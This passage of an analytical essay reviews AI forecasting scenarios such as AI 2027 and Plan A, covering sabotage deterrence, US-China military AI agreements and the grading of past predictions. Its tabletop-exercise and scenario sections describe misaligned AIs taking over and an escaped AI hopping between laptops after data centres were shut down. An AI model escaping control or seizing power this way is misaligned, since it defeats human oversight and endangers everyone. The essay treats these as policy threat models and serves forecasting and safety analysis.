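Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, built a strategy around this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The threat of this sabotage should deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already roughly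 in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, objects in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that there are no clear red lines. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation for an attack that has happened, while under MAIM a government would have to begin hostilities based on a forecast about someone else's software, and could start an unnecessary war if the forecast is wrong.

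Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. According to the figures in *AI 2027*, an attack that slows progress by 25% stretches a year of work to 16 months, and one that slows it by 40% stretches it to 20 months. In a race where the leader is two or three months ahead, an eight-month delay could easily change who wins. But it wouldn't stop anyone from getting superintelligence for long, and the victim would have good reason to retaliate in kind.

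Pimpale argues that sabotage works only early on, because once the lead is large the leader has already trained the AIs that matter. A lagging country's other options look poor. It can build more silos and submarines, but it may have to pay more for each one than the leader pays to counter it. It can propose a treaty, but the leader has little incentive to sign. These constraints give the weaker side reasons to act soon.

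The danger could therefore come years before the interceptors are ready, so a scenario that dates the crisis to their completion probably dates it too late. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack if they merely believe that AI will make their arsenals vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as causes of risk.

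### Buterin's argument that defenders advance too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection in his 2025 essay *My response to AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives quickly, but objects that the scenario's "race" ending gives the attacker extraordinary technology and leaves everyone else with roughly what exists today.

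In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the leading AI can cover fields and forests with factories by the time of the biological attack in 2030. Buterin argues that the second-best AI should then at least be able to put air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors in buildings. He also expects defenders to win in cybersecurity eventually, because AI can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, citing a theory paper that they interpret as predicting that better AI will eventually favour cyberdefence.

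In the race ending, however, all the best AIs are on the same side by 2030, and they would design the filters and sensors that Buterin's defence relies on. They could supply bad ones, or none at all. His defence needs several strong AIs that don't cooperate against humans. It therefore helps show that a world with many competing AIs would be safer, but does less to refute the scenario as written.

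Between states, the argument is strongest when the lead is short, because a country three months behind would have almost the same defensive technology as the leader, but a country several years behind might not. The difficulty of defense also depends on the type of attack. Defending against a pandemic requires protecting nearly every building, while a nuclear power needs only one surviving submarine to retaliate.

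### How quickly armed forces adopt new technology

All of these calculations assume that armed forces use what their industries and laboratories can provide, but armed forces are often slow to do so. The United States chose the builder of its F-35 fighter in 2001 but did not approve full-rate production until 2024. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but delivered hundreds.

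*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* calls the American and European defence establishments rigid and slow-moving. They still depend heavily on crewed ships and aircraft that are expensive and vulnerable. Their missiles cost millions of dollars each, and factories make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year. Even if the economy doubled every year, this wouldn't change unless the military also changed what it ordered.

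*AI 2027* does include some of this friction. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins to buy much more from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the work. The friction largely disappears in 2028, when commanders take humans out of the loop because they fear China.

War can have that effect, as the growth of Ukraine's drone industry showed. It is less clear that a rivalry without fighting would be enough, since Replicator was a response to China and still missed its target.

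If both sides were equally slow to adopt new weapons, the balance between them would stay the same and each stage would come later. But if the United States had a two-year industrial lead and took 18 months longer than China to get new weapons to its forces, its effective lead would be six months. With output doubling every year, its effective production advantage would be 1.4 to one instead of four to one. A forecaster should therefore subtract any difference in adoption time from the lead before calculating the ratio. Nobody has a good estimate of that difference for the United States and China.

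### What governments have agreed on military AI

States have made few commitments that would slow this down. In 2023, the United States launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but China did not. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again at their September 2026 summit, where they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced that they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

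Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Other accounts of the agreement are vaguer. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes a rule for major military decisions, which is narrower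 than Bessent's "always", and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

Even the older and narrower nuclear principle of keeping a "human in the loop" lacks detail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls it necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions and have no way to hold each other to account. The nuclear powers haven't held sustained talks on how each would apply it.

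The statements concern only who decides to use force. None of them limits how many drones or interceptors a country may build or how it may use AI to design them, and none bars it from hacking a rival's data centres. They also don't specify how much a human has to understand or how long the decision should take. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs human permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

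## Choosing what governments do

A growth model can estimate how a limit on robots would affect the economy, but not whether governments will impose one, so forecasters have to assume what governments will do. These assumptions can matter more than any technical estimate. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a single agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is several times the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates in any of their forecasts.

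Sometimes the effect of a choice is fairly easy to calculate. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States make frontier companies spend no more than 20% of their computing power on research and training, compared with perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. If software progress rises with the square root of the computing power available for research, the cut would slow it by about 37%, which is within his range. But this calculation doesn't help estimate how likely Congress is to pass such a rule.

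Foresight scenarios are written to test policies, so they can leave open what governments do. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, leaves out any intervention by the UK government. A scenario that tells a single story with dates, by contrast, has to specify what the president does.

### The branch in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is speeding up research 50-fold, but the company doesn't know whether it has the goals its developers intended. DeepCent is two months behind. In the race ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps Agent-4 running after some quick fixes. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down and has more transparent successors built. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the government also uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the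 president direct industry, to transfer computing power to OpenBrain from its American rivals.

The politics of the two endings are otherwise similar. A small group makes the decisions in secret, and American leaders won't accept falling behind China. Neither ending has a deal until the American side has superintelligent AIs. The slowdown lasts months, and the race continues throughout. The branch therefore explores the effect of one decision during a race, but not what would happen if governments called off the race earlier.

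### How a tabletop exercise runs

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises. According to Kokotajlo, most start in the world of *AI 2027*, or in a version set between 2028 and 2030, a few months before AI automates AI research. Each player takes the role of someone such as a president or a company's chief executive, and tries to do what that person would realistically do. One player controls the AIs and decides whether they are aligned. The game lasts six or seven turns, covering about a year.

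In most games, the United States and China race while the president and the AI companies struggle for control. Other countries realise late what is happening, and the public is angry but achieves little. By the end, superintelligent AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but company leaders told them to go faster.

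Exercises like this can reveal moves that a single author would miss, because each player is looking for an advantage. Three or four games ended in the same situation without anyone planning it. An AI had escaped, and governments had responded by shutting down most of the world's data centres. The United States, China or both were running a small secret project on smuggled chips, while the escaped AI moved from one group of laptops to another. The games ended before it was clear who would win.

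How often an outcome occurs in these games isn't a reliable estimate of its real-world probability, because the organisers choose the starting point and one player's decision about alignment largely determines the ending. People who agree to play may also take AI more seriously than a real cabinet would.

About ten of the exercises began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but in roughly two of them a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. Even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders, two failures in ten exercises would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Because these exercises started with an agreement, they also can't show how likely the two countries are to reach one.

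### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published before Plan A, describes the group's method for testing policies. Someone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone has a reason to act differently. If nobody can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

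One example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Such a law may prevent some reckless product releases before OpenBrain has to decide about Agent-4. But it doesn't help much when the company has to choose between risking loss of control and letting DeepCent take the lead. Retraining programmes have a similar problem, because AI that can do all desk work may soon be able to do the jobs that people are retraining for.

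The method also changed Plan A. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their present-day policy priorities.

Passing the test shows only that someone can imagine how a policy might work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that describing a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. One reader objected that leaders such as Trump often don't follow their country's interests. The group lets writers include such behavior if they explain why the leader acts that way. The explanation makes the story more coherent, but it doesn't help predict which leaders will behave this way.

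### The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI is the main issue in the scenario's 2028 election, and the next president has five broad options. Plan D lets the companies race. Plan C uses up America's few months' lead on safety measures, and Plan B does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI. Plan S stops the development of new AI models. Plan A is a deal with China that each side can verify. There are also short scenarios for the other plans. In those for B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check that it is complying.

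The deal begins in 2029 with a pause of about six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries gain control of the chips by letting factories send new ones only to licensed customers and having inspectors trace existing ones through sales records. Both go to data centres that each side can audit. Data centres that serve customers keep users' activity private, while those that train AI publish their logs. Each country still regulates its own companies, but the two governments jointly raise a shared limit on AI abilities.

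They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in closely guarded data centres. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though the authors would wait longer if alignment remained unsolved.

Computing power keeps growing throughout, so a renewed race would be faster than the original. Kokotajlo suggests a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The plan therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Their chips stop working unless they receive codes from the rival country. The United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its new ones in a country such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

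| Choice | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do about AI that may be misaligned | Keep using it after quick fixes | Shut it down and build a more transparent one | Limit AI progress before research is fully automated |
| Who develops frontier AI in America | OpenBrain leads | OpenBrain, with its rivals' computing power | Several competing companies |
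| Whether to make a deal with China | A sham deal in 2029 | The President refuses in February 2028 and agrees in July | A verified deal in 2029 |
| What the public can see | Very little | Very little | Logs of frontier training |
| When superintelligence arrives | By mid-2028 | By mid-2028 | 2040 |

### The chips that inspectors don't find

The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume the other side has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that this project would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, which is one reason they want to solve alignment within about a decade.

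Smuggling may make 98.5% hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's computing power. At that share, inspectors who found every legal chip would still have to find over 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5% overall.

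Chips already smuggled into China would matter less as its total computing power grew. If that total doubled every seven months, as the world's has recently, they would make up only about 1% of it after three years. But this works only if smuggling falls sharply and governments track new chips well before the deal. Kokotajlo also worries that China might not know where all its smuggled chips are, and so couldn't prove its honesty even if it wanted to. He thinks America should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

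### Checking the economic results

The mid-2030s pause limits how capable each AI becomes, but not how many AIs there are. Kokotajlo expects their number to double perhaps once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. He expects this growth to eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows.

In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling a restricted number of permits for computing power and robots. By 2036–37, only about 8% of the US population (including children) has paid work, compared with nearly half today.

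In the scenario, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. That is average growth of about 70% a year, or one doubling every 1.3 years. Doubling every year would multiply GDP by 1,024 over the decade, so "doubling every year" describes the upper limit of growth, not the average.

The figures are consistent if growth takes a few years to build up. For example, growth of 10%, 30%, 60% and 85% in the first four years and 90% in each of the next six multiplies the economy by about 200.

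Plan A's economy doubles every 1.3 years, which is close to Binder's central estimate for an automated economy that reinvests all its output. When people consume part of the output, Binder's doubling time is 2.2 years, so output rises only 23-fold over a decade. Plan A's growth therefore looks high for a society that pays its citizens very large incomes, though Binder measures physical output instead of GDP.

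These incomes come from a "citizen's dividend", funded partly by the permit fees. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* instead reports $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035.

Both 2035 dividends look too high next to the scenario's GDP growth. American output per person is now about $90,000 a year. If it reached $130,000 by 2032 and then doubled every year, it would be about $1 million in 2035. The smaller dividend would use up most of that, and the larger one would exceed it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so they probably use a different price measure from the GDP figures, and forecasters shouldn't combine the two.

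### Whether leaders would agree

One reader of the announcement objected that Plan A requires politicians to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. This reader thinks most politicians see the two policies as unrelated. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such an outlandish document would persuade policymakers.

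The authors largely agree that adoption is unlikely, giving a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if they did, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe, which is the most weight its prosperous 2030s deserve as a prediction.

Kokotajlo argues that the plan should be taken seriously because political positions can change very quickly. The Trump administration had strongly opposed licensing AI, then ordered restrictions on a Claude model because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. In the exercises, the United States and China have agreed several times to unplug their data centres, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped.

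China would also have to want the deal, and Kokotajlo thinks its leaders would probably refuse today because they expect to win in the long run. They might change their minds if they decided that America's advantage in chips would keep them behind. Under the deal, China would gain access to American research methods, while the United States would keep its lead in computing power.

Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, argues that domestic concerns may influence AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo has largely accepted this and wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies. He thinks such regulation would also slow China, whose companies copy many American ideas.

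The AI Futures Project's own forecasts are another reason to start earlier. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in November the group said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If either forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent the automated research it is meant to control.

### Whether governments would take over the companies

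The reader who doubted that politicians would accept the premise also asked why a government that thought AI companies were dangerously powerful would leave them in private hands. It could use the Defense Production Act and cite past nationalisations as precedent. In an election dominated by AI, a takeover might also be the simplest promise to explain. The reader cited the United States' former ban on alcohol as evidence that drastic measures are possible.

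This is a serious gap in the scenario, especially since the government already redistributes the companies' computing power in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan A does include some protection against the abuse of such power. If companies have to publish how they train their AIs, the public and rival firms can see whether a president is giving those AIs a secret political agenda. Rivals can also catch up, which makes any one company less valuable to control. Kokotajlo admits that these protections wouldn't stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. One exercise ended with aligned AIs and an American dictator who divided the world with Xi Jinping.

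### Whether either side would cheat

Kokotajlo's main reply to concerns about cheating is that a secret project would have too little computing power to overtake the public ones. If a hidden project with 1% of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in much less time. Anyone who fears the hidden project should therefore fear having no deal even more. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to a race, but it doesn't show that Plan A is safe.

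In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that two governments afraid of AI would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. The deal therefore depends on inspections and the threat of punishment.

Tom Davidson, co-author of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, has questioned whether a country would carry out that threat. A country that destroyed its rival's new data centres would expect to lose its own in return, with enormous damage to its economy. It might decide not to respond to the violation, and the race would then resume with all the extra computing power available.

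Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should have serious consequences, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He accepts that leaders might do nothing if they thought the other side's project was probably safe, and says everyone would then have to hope that it was.

Davidson would rather stop the growth in computing power and let software improve. If the deal then broke down, countries would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power could also allow AI designs that are safer but less efficient. Davidson's version seems better if governments would hesitate to destroy valuable data centres, and Kokotajlo's if new algorithms are the main danger.

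### Whether the slowdown is the right length

Some critics think Plan A is far too fast. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AIs as good as top experts couldn't work for years without producing superintelligence. Others expect someone to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and want to restrict what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. He was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support.

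One participant in that discussion gave an example of how the controls on algorithms might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it acts, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a small change in a safety measurement. The participant doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

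Kokotajlo similarly worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. Publishing training logs would let rival companies and outside scientists point out mistakes, but a regulator would still have to act on their warnings.

The same participant preferred to dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding the industry could take 10 to 20 years, so it would be much less dangerous if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had stopped.

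There are also reasons not to wait too long. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms agreements often fail. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Training AI gets cheaper every year, and other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime.

If a deal had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only a 13% chance of lasting through a 40-year shutdown. This favours Plan A over a long shutdown if the race that followed would be equally fast in both cases. But the race after a shutdown would start much more slowly if governments had first dismantled the chip industry.

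## Checking a scenario against events and criticism

The first dates in these scenarios have passed, so readers can now compare the early parts with events. *AI 2027* takes some preparation to check because it is a story, not a list of forecasting questions. Its main company is fictional, several of its turning points happen in secret, and it doesn't mark which details its authors are confident in.

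### How to score a scenario

A fair check has five steps:

1. List every claim that has a date, including implied ones.
2. Separate forecasts from scenery, the details that a story needs but its writers don't expect to come true.
3. Decide what evidence will settle each claim before looking at what happened.
4. Score the claims that are due and leave the rest open.
5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend.

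In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely for the main lines of the story, such as misalignment and government involvement. They also had to give their fictional AIs particular goals to fill out the story, but they thought those goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If real AIs turn out to have other goals, that is little evidence against the rest of the forecast.

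A scenario's claims can be hard to check. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain earning $35 billion in 2026, but it also gives $55 billion as the leading company's annualised revenue by the end of that year. Both figures can be right, because the first covers the whole year and the second projects the latest rate of sales over a full year. The scenario also has "the stock market" rising 30% in 2026 but doesn't name an index.

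Other claims may take a long time to settle. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that a verdict on Anthropic's forecast could come late if companies keep their most powerful models to themselves. A grader can reduce later arguments by stating what evidence would change each verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026) does this for its eight verdicts on an earlier essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027.

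The usual measure for claims with probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) suits this method because, in each of five categories, it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Scenarios rarely give such numbers for single events, so graders mostly count hits and misses.

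### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He wrote that anyone who held that against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021.

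*Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), by a forum user named Jonny, is the most complete grading of the scenario. It covers the claims for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Jonny's total row lists eight claims as partly right and six as wrong, which doesn't match the yearly figures. Jonny also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to base it on. Multiplying difficulty by correctness stops a forecaster from earning a high score with easy claims.

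The grading was quick and not fully independent. Jonny spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author. Readers disagreed with some verdicts. Jonny listed Kokotajlo's claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 among those that seemed most off, but one commenter thought it "completely on the money". Jonny also had an AI model, o3-mini, grade the claims for 2022 and 2023 without web search. It graded a prediction for 2030 that could not yet be checked, and its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

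The State of AI Report (2026) offers a rough baseline, because each edition makes predictions for the following year that are later graded in the next. Of 69 forecasts, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Scored the same way, Kokotajlo's essay gets 67%, even though it looked up to three years ahead rather than one. The comparison favors Kokotajlo somewhat, because the report's forecasts were meant to be falsifiable, while Jonny's list includes vague lines such as "the hype is building".

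In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for Asterisk, Kokotajlo reviewed what he had got right and wrong. He had correctly predicted AI models that write notes to themselves before answering, groups of AI agents that check each other's work, and American restrictions on chip sales to China, though the restrictions came two years earlier than he expected. He had also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all of them ran late. He predicted that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate platforms for each ideology, which hardly happened. He thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

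The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that people with bullish forecasts underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he hadn't predicted robots everywhere or faster GDP growth by 2026, and that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. That is a fair defence against the charge that he is too optimistic in general. It also means that the essay's good record comes almost entirely from software. Its clearest claim about how fast industry can build factories was wrong, and the later steps in his scenarios depend on judgements of that kind.

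### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 by pace. A pace of 50% means that something changed half as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, which they summarised as 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lower, less flattering figures, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule and would have dominated the result.

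The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

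A survey of forecasters by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides a baseline for two of these results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey. Respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was much closer than theirs, but its benchmark forecast was no better.

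Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% figure to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario begins in April 2025 and moves from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after it starts. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The division assumes that the pace of 2025 will persist, which is questionable for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. By November, METR's results had put the AI-driven part of the acceleration ahead of the scenario.

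A 17% figure in the grading caused particular confusion. An article on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that this stood at only 17% of the forecast level. Kokotajlo replied that the forecasters had mostly revised their estimate of the starting point. For example, if they had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.6 and later decided that the real rise was from 1.05 to 1.35, the increase would match the prediction. Measured from the old starting point, however, it would be only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.3. In the same discussion, Lifland described the figure as progress being 17% slower than predicted, which is a very different result.

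Outside graders used looser standards. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put progress only about a month behind the scenario. But covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of 83%, and at that pace the events predicted for the end of 2027 would come more than six months late.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 claims, including many about security and politics. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, together 51% of the total. Another 13 were "emerging", four were behind and nine were not yet testable. The success rate depends on which claims are counted. It rises to 61% without the untestable claims, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well.

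### How it did in 2026

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had given later dates than the scenario's authors. After a year, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found "an unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. The table compares some of the scenario's claims with the evidence.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Due | What had happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast with AI | End of 2026 | About 1.7 times for overall progress at Anthropic by November | Ahead |
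| Coding AI excels at well-defined problems but struggles with long tasks, such as new video games | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 first finished Pokémon Red in May, taking about 112,000 steps | Roughly right |
| AI is only slightly worse than the best human hackers | February 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws by April 2026 | Ahead |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion | End of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic had about $60 billion between them in the spring | Ahead in spring |
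| The leading company is worth $1 trillion | April 2026 | Anthropic was reportedly raising money at $900 billion | Close |
| The Pentagon quietly buys more from the leading company | Late 2026 | It signed contracts, then tried to blacklist Anthropic | Partly right |
| China begins merging its AI research under one company | Mid-2026 | FutureSearch saw little from China by April | Open |

In the first row, events are ahead of the scenario, although they look slightly behind it. The scenario's 1.9 applies only to algorithms, which make up half of AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast under the scenario. The estimate from METR's data is higher, at 1.7.

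The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a scenario's score can depend on who grades it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk". A judge later blocked that decision. FutureSearch compared the dispute with a passage set in 2027, in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs inside OpenBrain. The events are similar, but in the scenario the government grows closer to the leading company, so a stricter grader could count the dispute as a miss.

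FutureSearch also took China's low profile as evidence that China would not play a major role. That was premature, because the scenario places China's big push in mid-2026. Much of that push would be hard to observe anyway, including the share of the country's computing power used by one group.

Most of the scenario's predictions about the public cannot be checked yet. It includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. Replying to critics, Kokotajlo and colleagues also stood by a prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. They noted that only 1% had recently named climate change. But in the scenario, 20% name AI in October 2027, after a whistleblower's leak, so the 4% must apply to an earlier month.

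A good score for 2025 and 2026 supports the rest of *AI 2027* less than it appears to. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based those years largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks, and that their uncertainty grows sharply from 2027. Many sceptics would have accepted the same trends. One commenter on the Second Thoughts article argued that the scenario is two stories, and that the ordinary progress in the first doesn't imply the sudden leap in the second.

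The two sides differ more clearly about 2027. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January and can do all coding by March. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will neither outperform most AI researchers or coders nor substantially speed up software projects. METR's findings already make the claim about software projects look doubtful, at least for projects inside Anthropic. Kokotajlo asked his critics to publish rival claims with dates, and the sceptic has done so.

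### Claims about robots and weapons

Nobody can yet check the scenario's main claims about the physical world. OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028, later that year production reaches a million robots a month, and the new drones and interceptors arrive by 2029. Only the assumption that American companies would have large robot fleets by 2027 can be checked soon, and Tesla's slow start is evidence against it.

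Most existing forecasting questions are not about robots or weapons. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited forecasts of that year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, but asked about neither. Sceptics have also offered the group bets, most of which depend on whether an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 or 2028. The group said it would prefer conditional bets on what would follow if one happened.

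Conditional questions would work well for forecasts about robots, and the humanoid shipment counts that market researchers already publish could settle them. One such question is how many humanoids the world will make in 2029 if AI can automate AI research by the end of 2027. If half the robots in *AI 2027* are humanoids, *AI 2027* implies at least 6 million. Denain and Rivière's estimates, which assume human managers, imply an annual rate of roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million by the end of 2029. A threshold of 3 million would therefore separate the two forecasts.

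Forecasts about weapons are harder to check because Kokotajlo and colleagues give no quantities for them, and governments keep many programmes secret. Usable questions would have to rely on things governments disclose, such as procurement budgets and the number of autonomous systems delivered. Conditional questions also go unanswered if the condition about AI research isn't met, so forecasters would need versions with several different dates.

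### The problem with long chains

A long scenario can go wrong at many points, even if its early claims hold up well. If it has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance of all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

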